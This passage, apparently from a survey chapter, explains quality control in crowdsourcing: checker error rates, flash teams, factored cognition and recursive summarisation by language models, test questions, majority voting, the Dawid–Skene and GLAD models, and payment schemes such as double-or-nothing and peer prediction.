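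A requester can add a checker after each step and have someone redo any work the checker rejects. How much this helps depends on two kinds of mistake, since a checker can accept bad work or reject good work. Suppose a worker is right with probability p, the checker catches a wrong result with probability c, and the checker rejects a right one with probability r. The chance that an accepted result is right is then

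p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − c)].

The shortening test gives realistic values for c and r. Workers made 126 suggestions, 37 of them ungrammatical. The Verify stage removed 19 of those 37, about half, but it also removed 15 of the 89 grammatical ones, or 17 percent. The share of ungrammatical suggestions fell from 29 percent to 20 percent. Verify cost 38 cents per paragraph, out of a total of $1.41.

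The table compares the ten-step chain at these rates with the same chain using a better checker. Each attempt and each check counts as one task.

| Checker after each step | Chance that all ten steps are right | Average number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 10 |
| Catches half of errors, rejects 17% of good work | 74% | 25 |
| Catches 90% of errors, rejects 5% of good work | 95% | 22 |

The better checker is also cheaper to use, because it sends good work back less often. A requester may therefore gain more from making results easy to check than from paying for more checks.

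Whether to check every step or only the final result depends on how reliable the steps are. Suppose a job has ten steps and the checker never makes mistakes. If each step is 95 percent reliable, checking only the final result and starting over after a failure takes about 18 tasks on average, while checking every step takes 21. If each step is only 80 percent reliable, most complete runs fail, so checking only the final result takes about 102 tasks, compared with 25 for checking every step.

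These calculations assume that the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the worker's, but that assumption can fail. In the blurred passage, "Please do ask" was a plausible start to a sentence, so a checker who saw the workers' version first might well have accepted it for the same reason they did.

### Plans that have to change

Find-Fix-Verify works because a programmer can list the stages of an edit in advance. Designing an app is harder to plan, and few of its parts suit people without training. *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams* (Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues, 2014) replaced microtask workers with specialists from oDesk, an online marketplace for freelancers. A flash team is a temporary group of specialists who follow a sequence of linked tasks. Each task has a defined input and output, so one person's sketch of a screen becomes the input to another's usability review. Each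 task has one member responsible for it, and software notifies people when their turn comes.

Retelny and colleagues had six teams build a small party-planning app from a sketch. Three were flash teams, and the other three had the same communication tools but made their own plans. All six produced a working app. The flash teams averaged 13 hours of work and the self-managed teams almost 24. Pay averaged about $264 per flash team and $455 per self-managed team.

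Members of the self-managed teams often invented work for themselves while they waited for a colleague, and these teams revised their designs less. The difference in hours was just significant in a one-tailed test (p = 0.05), which is the lowest p-value such a test can give with three teams on each side. The comparison does not show how the flash teams would have done against teams with a human manager.

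The app suited flash teams because the usual steps for designing one are well known. Several of the same researchers later tried flash teams on more open-ended projects. *Flash Organizations* (Valentine, Retelny and colleagues, 2017) reports that the teams "kept failing" because nobody could work out all the steps beforehand. The specialists had the right skills but were still following a fixed sequence, like workers on an assembly line.

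Valentine and colleagues' alternative, the flash organization, gives people roles in a hierarchy, as on a film crew, where a new sound engineer understands the job without knowing the director. The plan can change during the work. A worker who thinks it needs another task, another role or more time copies it, edits the copy and submits the changes to the person above for approval. Programmers commonly review changes to software in the same way. Three flash organizations used this system for projects that included designing a product and producing a game. They set up new teams when plans changed, and trained people in medical privacy rules when the marketplace had no suitable expert.

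The drawback is that software can automate less of the management when the plan keeps changing, because a program can specify less in advance about a job that depends on discoveries made along the way. A flash organization also fits Quinn and Bederson's definition of human computation less well, because the participants can rewrite the process that directs them.

### From crowds to language models

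AI researchers took up the division of work because people may need to judge AI answers that are too long or too difficult for any one person to check. Ought, a nonprofit research organisation, used the term "factored cognition" for solving a hard problem through many small pieces of thinking, each done by someone who sees little of the rest. In experiments in 2018, it had programmers take turns on a problem for ten minutes each, working from the notes and code that others had left. Because this design is iterative, each newcomer has to spend part of their turn working out what the earlier people meant.

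In 2021, OpenAI used a split-then-combine design to summarise books. A version of the language model GPT-3 summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. Annotators compared the model's summaries of these smaller pieces, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices with RLHF. An annotator could judge a summary of a passage without reading the entire book.

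OpenAI then asked people who had read the books to rate the final summaries. They gave the best model's summaries 6 out of 7 only about 5 percent of the time, while summaries written by people averaged about 6. Current models are far more capable than GPT-3, so these scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the difficulty with judging parts separately doesn't depend on the model. A remark in the second chapter of a detective novel may matter only because of what happens in the last one, and an annotator who sees just the second chapter has no reason to object if the summary leaves the remark out.

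Developers can also keep a crowd workflow and replace the workers with a language model. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) reviews 107 papers to help them do this. A chain is a series of calls to a language model in which the output of one call feeds into another. The review matches designers' goals with ways of arranging the calls. For more creative results, for example, it recommends getting varied responses, either by asking for several answers to the same question or by letting the workers or model calls communicate. In the company-name experiment, however, people who saw one another's suggestions produced less varied names, which is a reason for caution about the second method.

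Some features of a crowd workflow serve a different purpose when a model does the work. Find-Fix-Verify separates finding from fixing partly because some workers do as little as they can for their pay. A language model isn't paid, but it may still overlook errors when a single request covers a whole document. The Verify step uses five people who didn't write the suggestions. Calling the model that wrote them five more times is a weaker check, because it may make the same mistake each time.

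## Detecting and correcting wrong answers

A requester can look for bad work during the job by including questions with known answers, which help to show whether a worker can be trusted. Afterwards, an algorithm can compare several people's answers to the same question and estimate which is right.

### Checks during the work

Requesters can give workers a qualification test before any paid work. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) explain in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* that a Mechanical Turk requester could also admit only workers who had a minimum acceptance rate for their earlier answers. Karger, Oh and Shah (2011) note in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* that an entrance exam adds to the cost and can't guarantee that people will keep trying after passing.

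Test questions, which have known answers, continue the exam during the job. The requester mixes them into the ordinary work and tracks each person's score. Someone who guesses at random has a (1/2)^k chance of answering all k yes-or-no questions correctly, which is about 3 percent for five questions and 0.1 percent for ten.

Requiring a perfect score excludes many good workers, though. A worker who is right 90 percent of the time gets ten out of ten only 35 percent of the time. With a pass mark of eight, 93 percent of such workers pass, but so do 5.5 percent of guessers and 68 percent of workers who are right only 80 percent of the time. Ten questions are therefore much better at excluding guessers than at separating good workers from mediocre ones. Even twenty questions give only a rough estimate of accuracy. If a worker answers 16 of them correctly, the 95 percent confidence interval runs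 from about 58 to 92 percent.

These odds are also based on "yes" and "no" being equally common among the test questions. *Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty* describes a Facebook system for finding content that breaks the site's rules, where violations often make up less than 0.1 percent of all content. If the test questions had the same mix, a worker who always answered "no violation" would almost always pass. The requester therefore has to make the rare cases far more common in the test than they are in the real data.

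An attention check is a question that anyone who reads it can answer, such as an instruction to choose the third option. It catches people who click without reading, but it doesn't measure skill, and AI programs can pass it. Requesters can also show someone the same item twice. A person guessing between "yes" and "no" will contradict themselves half the time. However, repeating items doesn't catch someone who always answers "yes" or someone who has misunderstood the instructions, because their answers are consistent.

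Workers can learn to recognise test questions. Requesters tend to reuse a small set, because good test questions need an expert to supply the answers and are therefore expensive. Each worker normally sees an ordinary item only once, so anything that appears twice is probably a test. If every page of work contains one test question drawn at random from a set of 50, a worker is more likely than not to see a repeat within nine pages. The worker can then answer the familiar questions carefully and guess the rest. A worker who fails may also return under a new account, already knowing some of the answers, and Karger and colleagues consider this impossible to prevent. Workers have more reason to cheat in these ways when their pay depends on the score. Requesters can make test questions harder to spot by replacing them often and by repeating some ordinary items as well.

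### Known and unknown words in reCAPTCHA

The reCAPTCHA system avoided the shortage of test questions by making new ones from its users' answers. A CAPTCHA is a puzzle, typically distorted text, that websites use to keep out automated programs. Von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues (*reCAPTCHA*, 2008) used these puzzles to transcribe old books and newspapers that software could not read reliably. Each word went through the following steps.

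1. Two text-recognition programs read the scanned page. If they disagreed about a word, or the word was not in a dictionary, the system marked it as suspicious.
2. A visitor to a website saw two distorted words in random order. One was a suspicious word, and the other was a control word whose spelling the system already had.
3. If the visitor typed the control word correctly, the system let them in and recorded their answer for the suspicious word.
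4. Each visitor's answer counted as one vote, and each program's reading counted as half a vote. The system accepted a spelling once it had at least 2.5 votes.
5. If the first three visitors agreed on a spelling that neither program had produced, the word became a control word for later visitors.

Two visitors who agreed with each other and with one of the programs were therefore enough to settle a word's spelling, which happened for 68 percent of the suspicious words. In its first year, the system collected correct spellings for more than 440 million suspicious words.

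Visitors had little chance of gaming the test, because programs had failed to read both the control word and the unknown word, so the two looked alike. There were more than 100,000 control words, too many to memorise easily. Wrong answers could turn into control words, but von Ahn and colleagues calculated that a program guessing at random had a one in 10^15 chance of causing this, because it would first have to guess three control words. The calculation doesn't cover people who can read the control words and agree to type the same wrong answer for the unknown word. They would still have to guess which word was which, and several of them would have to receive the same unknown word.

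Von Ahn and colleagues checked the system's results on 24,080 words from *New York Times* articles. It got 99.1 percent right, compared with 83.5 percent for an ordinary text-recognition program. It made 216 errors, while the professional transcription used as the answer key had originally contained 189.

More votes would not have fixed many of the system's remaining errors. Sometimes both programs missed a word entirely, so no visitor saw it. Visitors also made certain predictable mistakes, and von Ahn and colleagues added a final step to correct them.

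### The arithmetic of majority voting

If three annotators label a photograph independently and each is right 80 percent of the time, the majority is right 89.6 percent of the time. This is the probability that all three are right (0.8³ = 0.512) plus the probability that exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384). With five annotators, the same method gives 94.2 percent.

Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, give the general formula. If 2N + 1 annotators are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

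Σ C(2N + 1, i) × p^(2N + 1 − i) × (1 − p)^i, summed from i = 0 to N.

Here i is the number of wrong answers, and C(2N + 1, i) is the number of ways to choose which annotators gave them.

| Accuracy of each annotator | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 25% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% |
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 99% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% | over 99.9% |

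Voting helps most when annotators are fairly good but not excellent. If they are usually wrong, extra votes make the result worse. Voting can also hurt when annotators differ in skill. A vote among three people with accuracies of 65, 80 and 95 percent is right 91 percent of the time, so the requester would do better to use only the best annotator's answers.

The figures in the table also hold only if annotators make errors independently. Suppose all five annotators mislabel the same 20 percent of the photographs, perhaps because the guidelines don't explain whether a wolf counts as a dog. The vote on those photographs is unanimous and wrong, so the requester pays five times as much for the same 80 percent accuracy a single annotator would give.

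In practice, people probably share some mistakes and not others. Suppose everyone gets the same 10 percent of photographs wrong, and each person independently labels eight-ninths of the rest correctly. Each person's accuracy is still 80 percent. Three annotators now reach 87 percent and five reach 89 percent, but adding more annotators can't raise accuracy above 90 percent.

A requester who looks only at how often annotators agree won't notice when they make the same mistakes. Two independent annotators who are each right 80 percent of the time agree on 68 percent of yes-or-no questions, whereas two who share all their mistakes agree on every question. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example from a project that marked names in text, where annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names.

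### How many workers match an expert

Snow and colleagues tested how well voting and averaging work with real people. In one of their five tasks, Mechanical Turk workers rated 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were overall. Ten workers rated each headline, and all 7,000 ratings cost $2. Six experts had already rated the same headlines. Snow and colleagues measured how closely the workers' average followed the experts' ratings, and compared this with how closely one expert followed the others.

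On average, four workers matched one expert, but the number varied widely by emotion. Two workers were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but joy took seven and surprise nine. For fear, even ten workers fell slightly short of one expert.

The result compares a group with an individual. Averaging removes some of the random variation in ratings, so four experts would presumably also have beaten one. The standard was also low for some emotions, because the experts agreed only moderately about anger and surprise.

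In another task, workers read sentences containing the word "president" and chose whether it meant the head of a company, the US president or the head of another country. The majority disagreed with the expert label on only one of 177 sentences. That label wrongly identified the president of Egypt as the head of a company, and nine of the ten workers disagreed with it.

Snow and colleagues then gave better workers more influence. In the simplest version, a worker with accuracy p gets a voting weight of log(p / (1 − p)). The weight is about 2.2 for a worker who is right 90 percent of the time and 0.4 for one who is right 60 percent of the time, so one 90 percent worker can outvote five 60 percent workers. A worker who guesses has a weight of zero. A worker who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so their "yes" counts as evidence for "no". Snow and colleagues used a more detailed version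 and estimated each worker's error rates from items that experts had labelled. Compared with simple voting, it raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 percentage points on one task and 3.4 on another.

### The Dawid–Skene model

A requester may have no expert labels from which to calculate the weights. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, faced this problem with medical records, where several clinicians may assess a patient whose true condition is unknown. If the true answers were available, it would be easy to count each clinician's mistakes. If the clinicians' error rates were available, it would be easy to work out the most probable answers. Dawid and Skene's model estimates both together, using three sets of unknowns:

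- zᵢ is the true label of item i.
- π(k) is the share of all items whose true label is k.
- θⱼ(k, l) is the probability that annotator j answers l when the true label is k. The table of these probabilities for one annotator is their confusion matrix.

The model assumes that once the true label is fixed, one annotator's answer doesn't affect the probability of another's. The calculation usually starts from the majority vote and then alternates between two steps.

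1. **Estimate the annotators.** Treat the current labels as correct. Set π(k) to the share of items with label k. To get θⱼ(k, l), take the items that annotator j labelled and whose current label is k, and find the share that they labelled l. When the current labels are probabilities, an item with a 70 percent chance of being k counts as 0.7 of an item.
2. **Estimate the labels.** For each item and each possible label k, multiply π(k) by θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ) for every annotator who labelled the item, where yᵢⱼ is the answer that annotator j gave. Divide each result by the total for all possible labels, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

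The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. This is an example of expectation–maximisation (EM), a general method for fitting models with hidden quantities. Dawid and Skene describe it as "slow but sure".

The table below lists five annotators' answers to whether each of ten photographs shows a dog. The last column gives the result of one round.

| Photograph | A | B | C | D | E | "Yes" votes | Probability of a dog |
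|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | no | no | 3 | 91% |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | yes | no | 3 | 91% |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | no | yes | 3 | 91% |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 5 | 98% |
| 5 | no | no | yes | yes | yes | 3 | 17% |
| 6 | no | no | yes | yes | no | 2 | 9% |
| 7 | no | no | yes | no | yes | 2 | 9% |
| 8 | no | no | no | yes | yes | 2 | 9% |
| 9 | yes | no | no | no | no | 1 | 23% |
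| 10 | no | yes | no | no | no | 1 | 23% |

By majority vote, the first five photographs show dogs and the other five don't, so π is 0.5 for each label. A said "yes" to four of the five supposed dogs and to one of the others. The first estimate of A's confusion matrix is therefore an 80 percent chance of saying "yes" to a dog and a 20 percent chance of saying "yes" to anything else. B has the same rates. C, D and E each said "yes" to three of the supposed dogs and two of the others, so their rates are 60 and 40 percent.

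For photograph 5, A and B said "no" while C, D and E said "yes". The two products are

- dog: 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.00432
- no dog: 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.02048

The probability of a dog is 0.00432 / (0.00432 + 0.02048), or 17 percent, so the model's answer is "no" despite a three-to-two majority for "yes". In the next round, A's estimated chance of recognising a dog rises from 80 to 86 percent. C's falls from 60 to 49 percent, which is close to C's 51 percent chance of saying "yes" to something else, so C's answers now carry almost no weight.

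A confusion matrix is more useful than a single accuracy score when annotators favor one answer. Someone who says "dog" whenever they are in doubt makes many mistakes, but their "not dog" is strong evidence that the picture doesn't show a dog. Passonneau and Carpenter show that an annotator who says "yes" 90 percent of the time regardless of the picture has no effect on the result, because each of their answers is equally probable whichever label is correct. They applied the model to Mechanical Turk labels of word meanings in sentences, with up to 25 annotators per sentence. The labels cost less than half as much as those from a conventional project with trained annotators, and the model gave a measure of certainty for each label.

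The model has no independent information about the true labels. In the example, A and B gained influence because they agreed with the majority on most photographs and with each other on nearly all of them. If they had shared a misunderstanding about photograph 5, the result would have been the same. The model would also fit the data equally well if every inferred label were reversed and every annotator were usually wrong. Starting the calculation from the majority vote leads to the more plausible interpretation, in which annotators are usually right.

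### Adding the difficulty of the item

Dawid and Skene's model gives an annotator the same error rates for a clear photograph and a blurred one. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, added difficulty in a model called GLAD. For a question with two possible answers, the probability that annotator i labels item j correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−αᵢβⱼ)),

where αᵢ is the annotator's skill and βⱼ, which is always positive, is the easiness of the item. Someone with a skill of 2 is right 88 percent of the time when β is 1, but only 55 percent of the time when β is 0.1. GLAD estimates skill, easiness and the true labels together, using the same kind of alternating steps.

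In a simulation with equal numbers of easy and hard images, GLAD mislabelled 4.5 percent of the images, Dawid and Skene's method 8.4 percent, and majority voting 11.2 percent. Whitehill and colleagues also gave Mechanical Turk workers the difficult task of judging whether the smiles in 160 photographs showed real enjoyment. GLAD matched the experts' labels for 78 percent of the photographs, compared with 72 percent for majority voting.

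These scores are less impressive than they look, because the experts put 102 of the 160 smiles in the "not enjoyment" group, and a program that always gave that answer would have scored 64 percent. Each photograph also had about 22 labels. If workers had independently been right 70 percent of the time, a majority vote of 21 workers would have been right about 97 percent of the time. Either the workers were barely better than chance, or many of them misread the same faces.

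GLAD can't represent a face that misleads most people, because in its formula a skilled annotator never does worse than guessing, however hard the item is.

Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) argue in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* that Dawid and Skene's model misses patterns in real ratings and that this can bias an AI system trained on the resulting labels. Their own model also allows for differences between items.

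### How many labels are enough

Karger and colleagues looked for the smallest number of labels that would keep errors below a chosen rate. They measured the quality of a crowd by q, the average of (2p − 1)² over all workers, where p is a worker's accuracy on yes-or-no questions. q is 1 if every worker is always right, 0.36 if everyone is right 80 percent of the time, and 0 if everyone guesses.

To see why there is a minimum, suppose a fraction q of the workers always answer correctly and the rest guess. Even a requester who could tell the two groups apart would have to toss a coin on any question that only guessers had answered. With n labels per question, the error rate is then ½(1 − q)^n. To get below 1 percent, the requester needs 11 labels per question if q is 0.3, and 38 if q is 0.1.

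Karger and colleagues proved that, for the least favourable crowd of quality q, the number of labels needed grows in proportion to (1/q) log(1/ε), where ε is the target error rate. They designed a method that needs only a constant multiple of this number. It assigns questions to workers at random and then, somewhat like Dawid and Skene's method, alternates between estimating the answers and estimating who is reliable. Majority voting needs a number that grows with 1/q². If q falls to a third, their method needs about three times as many labels and majority voting about nine times as many.

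The constant multiple can be large. When q is 0.3, the proof guarantees a 1 percent error rate only with about 565 labels per question, although the method did much better in simulations. Karger and colleagues also asked 28 Mechanical Turk workers to compare colours in 50 questions. Their method began to beat majority voting at around eight labels per question. With fewer labels, there was too little overlap between workers to learn who was reliable.

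AutoMan and the ImageNet team both bought extra answers when workers disagreed. Karger and colleagues proved that if workers come and go and the requester can't identify the good ones, this adaptive approach can't change how the cost grows in the worst case. It may still save a useful fraction of the budget, and for some crowds it saves much more. They conclude that a reliable record of each worker's past performance would make adaptive methods far more valuable.

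The proofs assume that every question is equally hard and that workers' errors are independent given each worker's accuracy, so they don't cover a question that misleads most of the crowd.

### A second label or a new item

A requester building a training set can spend additional money on checking existing labels or on labelling new items. More labels per item mean fewer mistakes, but more items give the model more to learn from. Sheng and colleagues compared these options by separating the cost of obtaining an item from the cost of labelling it.

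Suppose labels cost one cent each and annotators are right 80 percent of the time. If the photographs are free, $30 buys either 3,000 photographs with one label each or 1,000 with three. Majority voting on three labels raises accuracy from 80 to 90 percent, but the requester gives up two-thirds of the photographs. If each photograph costs ten cents, $130 buys either about 1,180 photographs with one label each or 1,000 with three. The requester then gives up only 15 percent of the photographs for the same gain in accuracy.

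Sheng and colleagues simulated noisy labels on 12 real data sets. They found that repeated labelling did not always help, but if the labels were noisy enough, it could improve the trained model even when new items were free. When items cost money, labelling everything several times could have a considerable advantage. Choosing which items to relabel was generally better still, because an item with two conflicting labels needs another label more than an item with a dozen identical ones. They got the best results by choosing items based on both the uncertainty in their existing labels and the uncertainty of a model trained on the data.

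*Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) similarly uses a small set of expert labels to estimate each annotator's accuracy. It then chooses which images to send to annotators so that as many as possible reach a given level of confidence.

Majority voting also discards information that a model could use, because a vote of three to two and a vote of five to nothing produce the same label. Sheng and colleagues suggest including a copy of the item in the training data for each different answer, weighted by its share of the votes. A model can then learn that an item was doubtful without the requester buying another label.

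### What counts as a wrong answer

All these methods work only if there is a right answer to estimate. Law and von Ahn distinguish between objective and cultural truth. Whether a patient has cancer is objective, and a biopsy could settle it even if every doctor who looked at the scan was wrong. Whether a piece of music is serene depends on the shared beliefs of its listeners, so an algorithm can find at most the consensus of a particular group.

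Karger and colleagues suggest treating both cases alike by defining the right answer as whatever most of the crowd would say. The methods then efficiently predict the result of a very large poll. Under this definition, a mistake that most people share counts as a correct answer, which is reasonable for questions about serenity but not for questions about cancer.

The choice of crowd can also decide the answer. Law and von Ahn mention that mothers may be stricter than college students about which websites count as pornographic. If a requester hires four students for every mother, Dawid and Skene's model will probably treat the students' standard as the truth and the mothers' stricter judgments as errors. It will then correct for the mothers' supposed bias, even if the labels are for a filter that parents will use.

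## Paying for effort and honest answers

Dawid and Skene's model estimates how accurate each annotator is, but it treats that accuracy as fixed. Most people make fewer mistakes when they try harder, and how hard they try may depend on what they earn. A requester who wants better answers can pay more for every task, or pay more only for good work.

### What extra pay buys

In 2009, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts of Yahoo Research tested the effect of higher pay on Mechanical Turk. Their 611 participants put jumbled traffic-camera photographs back in order, for at most ten cents per set. The camera took a picture every two seconds, so the order was hard to work out when traffic was slow, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *The “Dark Matter” of Social Interaction*. Participants on higher rates sorted more sets but were no more accurate.

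Mason and Watts explained this by anchoring, the tendency to judge an amount by the first figure one sees. Participants who earned more also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no better paid than the others. The form of payment did matter in a second experiment, where paying for each completed word-search puzzle produced better work for less money than paying for each word.

Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, offer a simpler explanation for the photograph result. Mason and Watts paid a fixed sum per task, so a worker earned more by doing a barely acceptable job and moving on to the next one. (The Gazette's account mentions a bonus for accuracy, which doesn't fit this description.)

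Yin and colleagues then made the bonus depend on performance. Each worker did two tasks, such as finding five differences between two pictures, with a bonus of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents for doing each one well. The size of the bonus had no measurable effect on performance when it was the same for both tasks, but changing it between tasks did. Workers whose bonus dropped from 32 cents to 4 found about 0.6 fewer differences on the second task than on the first, relative to workers offered 4 cents both times. This supports the anchoring explanation, since both groups could earn the same 4 cents on the second task.

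Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) found in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* that extra pay could improve quality. They planted 20 spelling mistakes in an article and asked 1,000 workers to find them for a base payment of 50 cents. One group received only the base payment, a second received an extra dollar however well they did, and a third received the extra dollar only if they found 75 percent of the mistakes that other workers had found. Both kinds of extra payment led workers to find about 1.3 more mistakes on average. The conditional bonus was cheaper, with total pay averaging 97 cents per worker instead of $1.50, because fewer than half the workers earned it.

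In follow-up experiments, a 5-cent bonus had little effect, while a $1 bonus again helped. Thresholds of 25 and 75 percent produced similar gains, although the gain at 25 percent could more easily have been due to chance. Requiring workers to match everything the others had found produced no clear gain, perhaps because some workers gave up.

The effect of a bonus also depended on the task. A bonus helped workers tell whether pairs of pictures were identical, but it did little for handwriting transcription, where workers already got 95 percent of the words right. It didn't help with recordings of heavily accented speech either, where workers got only 75 percent right. Workers who spent longer on the recordings did no better, so they probably couldn't make out the words however hard they tried. Ho and colleagues recommend running a small flat-rate pilot to check whether people who take longer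 do better work. If they don't, a bonus is unlikely to help.

A flat extra dollar improved proofreading in Ho and colleagues' study, but higher rates hadn't improved photo sorting in Mason and Watts's. One difference that may explain this is that Mason and Watts's workers could rush and use the time saved to earn more from the same requester, while Ho and colleagues let each person do the task only once.

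Ho and colleagues suggest fear of rejection as an explanation. Workers on Mechanical Turk don't know how good their work must be for the requester to accept it, so they may try harder when more money is at stake. Mason and Watts's instructions may have given participants a clearer idea of what was enough. To test the theory, Ho and colleagues promised some workers their base payment if they found a single mistake. With this guarantee, workers found 1.5 fewer mistakes if they had no bonus and 1.3 fewer if they had the unconditional dollar.

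Fear of rejection therefore seems to matter, but it can't easily explain the whole effect. The same figures imply that the extra dollar also raised the number of mistakes found by about 1.5 among workers with the guarantee, who had little to fear. Either they didn't believe the promise or they had another reason to work harder. *Pay for performance, satisfaction and retention in longitudinal crowdsourced research* reports that pay affected how satisfied Mechanical Turk workers were and whether they came back, but not how well they performed, which is closer to Mason and Watts's result. It also attributes the lack of an effect on performance to the risk of rejection.

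### Double or nothing

A bonus for correct answers gives workers a reason to guess rather than leave a question blank, because a guess may be right. In *Double or Nothing*, Shah and Zhou (2014) added an "I'm not sure" option and designed a payment rule that gives workers an incentive to use it honestly.

The requester chooses a confidence level T and hides some test questions among the ordinary ones. Each worker starts with a small reward. A correct answer to a test question multiplies the reward by 1/T, a skipped question leaves it unchanged, and a wrong answer reduces it to zero.

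Suppose a worker would earn R by skipping a particular test question and believes their best answer has probability p of being right. If they answer, they earn R/T with probability p and nothing otherwise, so their average earnings are

p × (R/T) + (1 − p) × 0 = (p/T) × R.

This is more than R only if p is greater than T. A worker who wants to earn as much as possible should therefore answer when their confidence is above T and skip when it is below. They don't know which questions are tests, so they should do this on every question.

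With T = 1/2, each correct answer doubles the reward. Shah and Zhou's example has three test questions and a starting reward of 10 cents, so a perfect score earns 80 cents. Suppose a worker is 90 percent sure of one multiple-choice answer, 70 percent sure of another and 40 percent sure of the third. Skipping all three earns 10 cents. Answering only the first earns 18 cents on average, and answering the first two earns 25.2 cents. Adding the third lowers the average to 20.2 cents.

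For yes-or-no questions, T must be above 1/2, because the answer a worker thinks more likely always has at least a 50 percent chance of being right. If T is 3/4, a correct answer raises the reward by a third.

Shah and Zhou proved that workers must lose everything over one mistake if the payment rule is to work and also meet a modest condition. The condition is that someone whose attempted test answers are all wrong gets the minimum payment. A worker who is exactly T confident must earn the same on average from answering as from skipping, or the threshold would be in the wrong place. If the minimum is zero, a worker who gets one question wrong and skips the rest earns nothing. So if they were exactly T confident about a second question, answering it would also have to earn nothing on average. Payments can't be negative, so they must get zero even if the second answer is right. The same argument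 extends to any number of questions.

People who guess also earn little under this rule. With three yes-or-no test questions and a maximum payment of 80 cents, someone who answers by tossing a coin earns 10 cents on average. If the requester instead paid separately for each correct answer, the same person would average 40 cents.

Even careful workers face a lot of risk. Someone who is right 90 percent of the time and answers all three test questions has a 27 percent chance of earning nothing. Shah and Zhou reply that workers do many short tasks, so their luck evens out, but it evens out less for someone who does only a few.

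In nine Mechanical Turk experiments, workers who could skip questions made far fewer mistakes on the ones they attempted than workers who had to answer everything, usually at no greater cost. Majority votes among the workers who answered were usually more accurate too. But the comparison group had neither the skip option nor the new payment rule, so the experiments don't show how much of the improvement came from the payments.

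### Scoring by agreement

Double or nothing requires some questions whose answers the requester already knows. Without such questions, the requester can reward people for giving the same answer as someone else.

Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish used this idea in the ESP Game, which they launched in 2003. It paired two strangers at random and showed them the same picture. They scored only when both had typed the same word. Since they couldn't communicate or see each other's typing, their best strategy was usually to describe the picture. Once enough pairs had agreed on a word, the game banned it for that picture, so later players had to find new ones.

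In four months, 13,630 people produced almost 1.3 million labels for about 294,000 pictures, without pay. Von Ahn and Dabbish asked 15 people to check the labels on 20 of the pictures. The checkers judged that 85 percent of the labels would be useful in describing the picture and that fewer than 2 percent had nothing to do with it.

The scoring rewarded obvious words more than informative ones. A player who recognised a Burmese cat would do better to type "cat", because a partner was more likely to think of it. Stephen Robertson, Milan Vojnovic and Ingmar Weber demonstrated the problem in *Rethinking the ESP Game* (2009) with a program that played without looking at the pictures. It used the off-limits words to predict what else people might type, such as "clouds" when "sky" was off-limits. It agreed with its human partner on 69 percent of all pictures, and on 81 percent of those with at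 least one off-limits word.

### Peer prediction

Paying for agreement can also make people hide an unusual opinion. Suppose a website asks diners whether they liked a restaurant. Past reviews show that if one diner liked a restaurant, there is an 80 percent chance that another did too. If the first diner disliked it, there is still a 60 percent chance that the second liked it. If the site pays a dollar for matching another diner's answer, someone who disliked the food will earn more on average by saying they liked it.

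Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a solution in 2005 called peer prediction. The site treats each review as a forecast of what another diner will say, and pays according to how good the forecast turns out to be. "I liked it" becomes a forecast that the other diner has an 80 percent chance of liking the restaurant, and "I disliked it" becomes a forecast of 60 percent. One suitable payment, in dollars, is

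1 − (x − q)²,

where q is the forecast and x is 1 if the other diner reports liking the restaurant and 0 if not. A formula like this is called a proper scoring rule, because people earn the most on average when the forecast matches what they really believe. The table shows a diner's average earnings if the other diner is honest.

| Real opinion | Review | Paying $1 for a match | Peer prediction |
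|---|---|---|---|
| Liked it | "Liked it" | 80 cents | 84 cents |
| Liked it | "Disliked it" | 20 cents | 80 cents |
| Disliked it | "Liked it" | 60 cents | 72 cents |
| Disliked it | "Disliked it" | 40 cents | 76 cents |

Under peer prediction, both kinds of diner earn the most by answering honestly. The advantage here is only 4 cents, but the site can increase it by multiplying all the payments and then subtracting a fixed amount.

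The site needs the 80 and 60 percent figures in advance, and it may not have them for a new kind of question. Diners could also coordinate. If everyone writes "liked it" regardless of the food, each review counts as an 80 percent forecast of something that always happens, and each diner earns 96 cents, compared with an average of 82 cents for honest diners.

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, doesn't require the requester to know any probabilities. Respondents give their own answer and also predict what share of people will give each answer. An answer then earns

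ln(actual share / predicted share),

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. A second payment rewards accurate predictions.

Suppose 35 of 100 diners disliked the restaurant. They predict that 40 percent of diners will say they disliked it, while the other 65 predict 20 percent. The geometric mean of all 100 predictions is about 25 percent, so "disliked it" is more common than predicted and scores ln(0.35/0.25), or about 0.3. "Liked it" is less common than predicted and scores about −0.1, even though most diners gave that answer.

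The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about others. Someone who disliked the food will expect more complaints than the average diner predicts, so they should expect "disliked it" to be surprisingly common. Prelec proved that honesty is each person's best response if everyone else is honest. The proof requires a large group whose members start from the same background beliefs. Few respondents could work out why the formula rewards honesty.

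### Subtracting agreement on unrelated tasks

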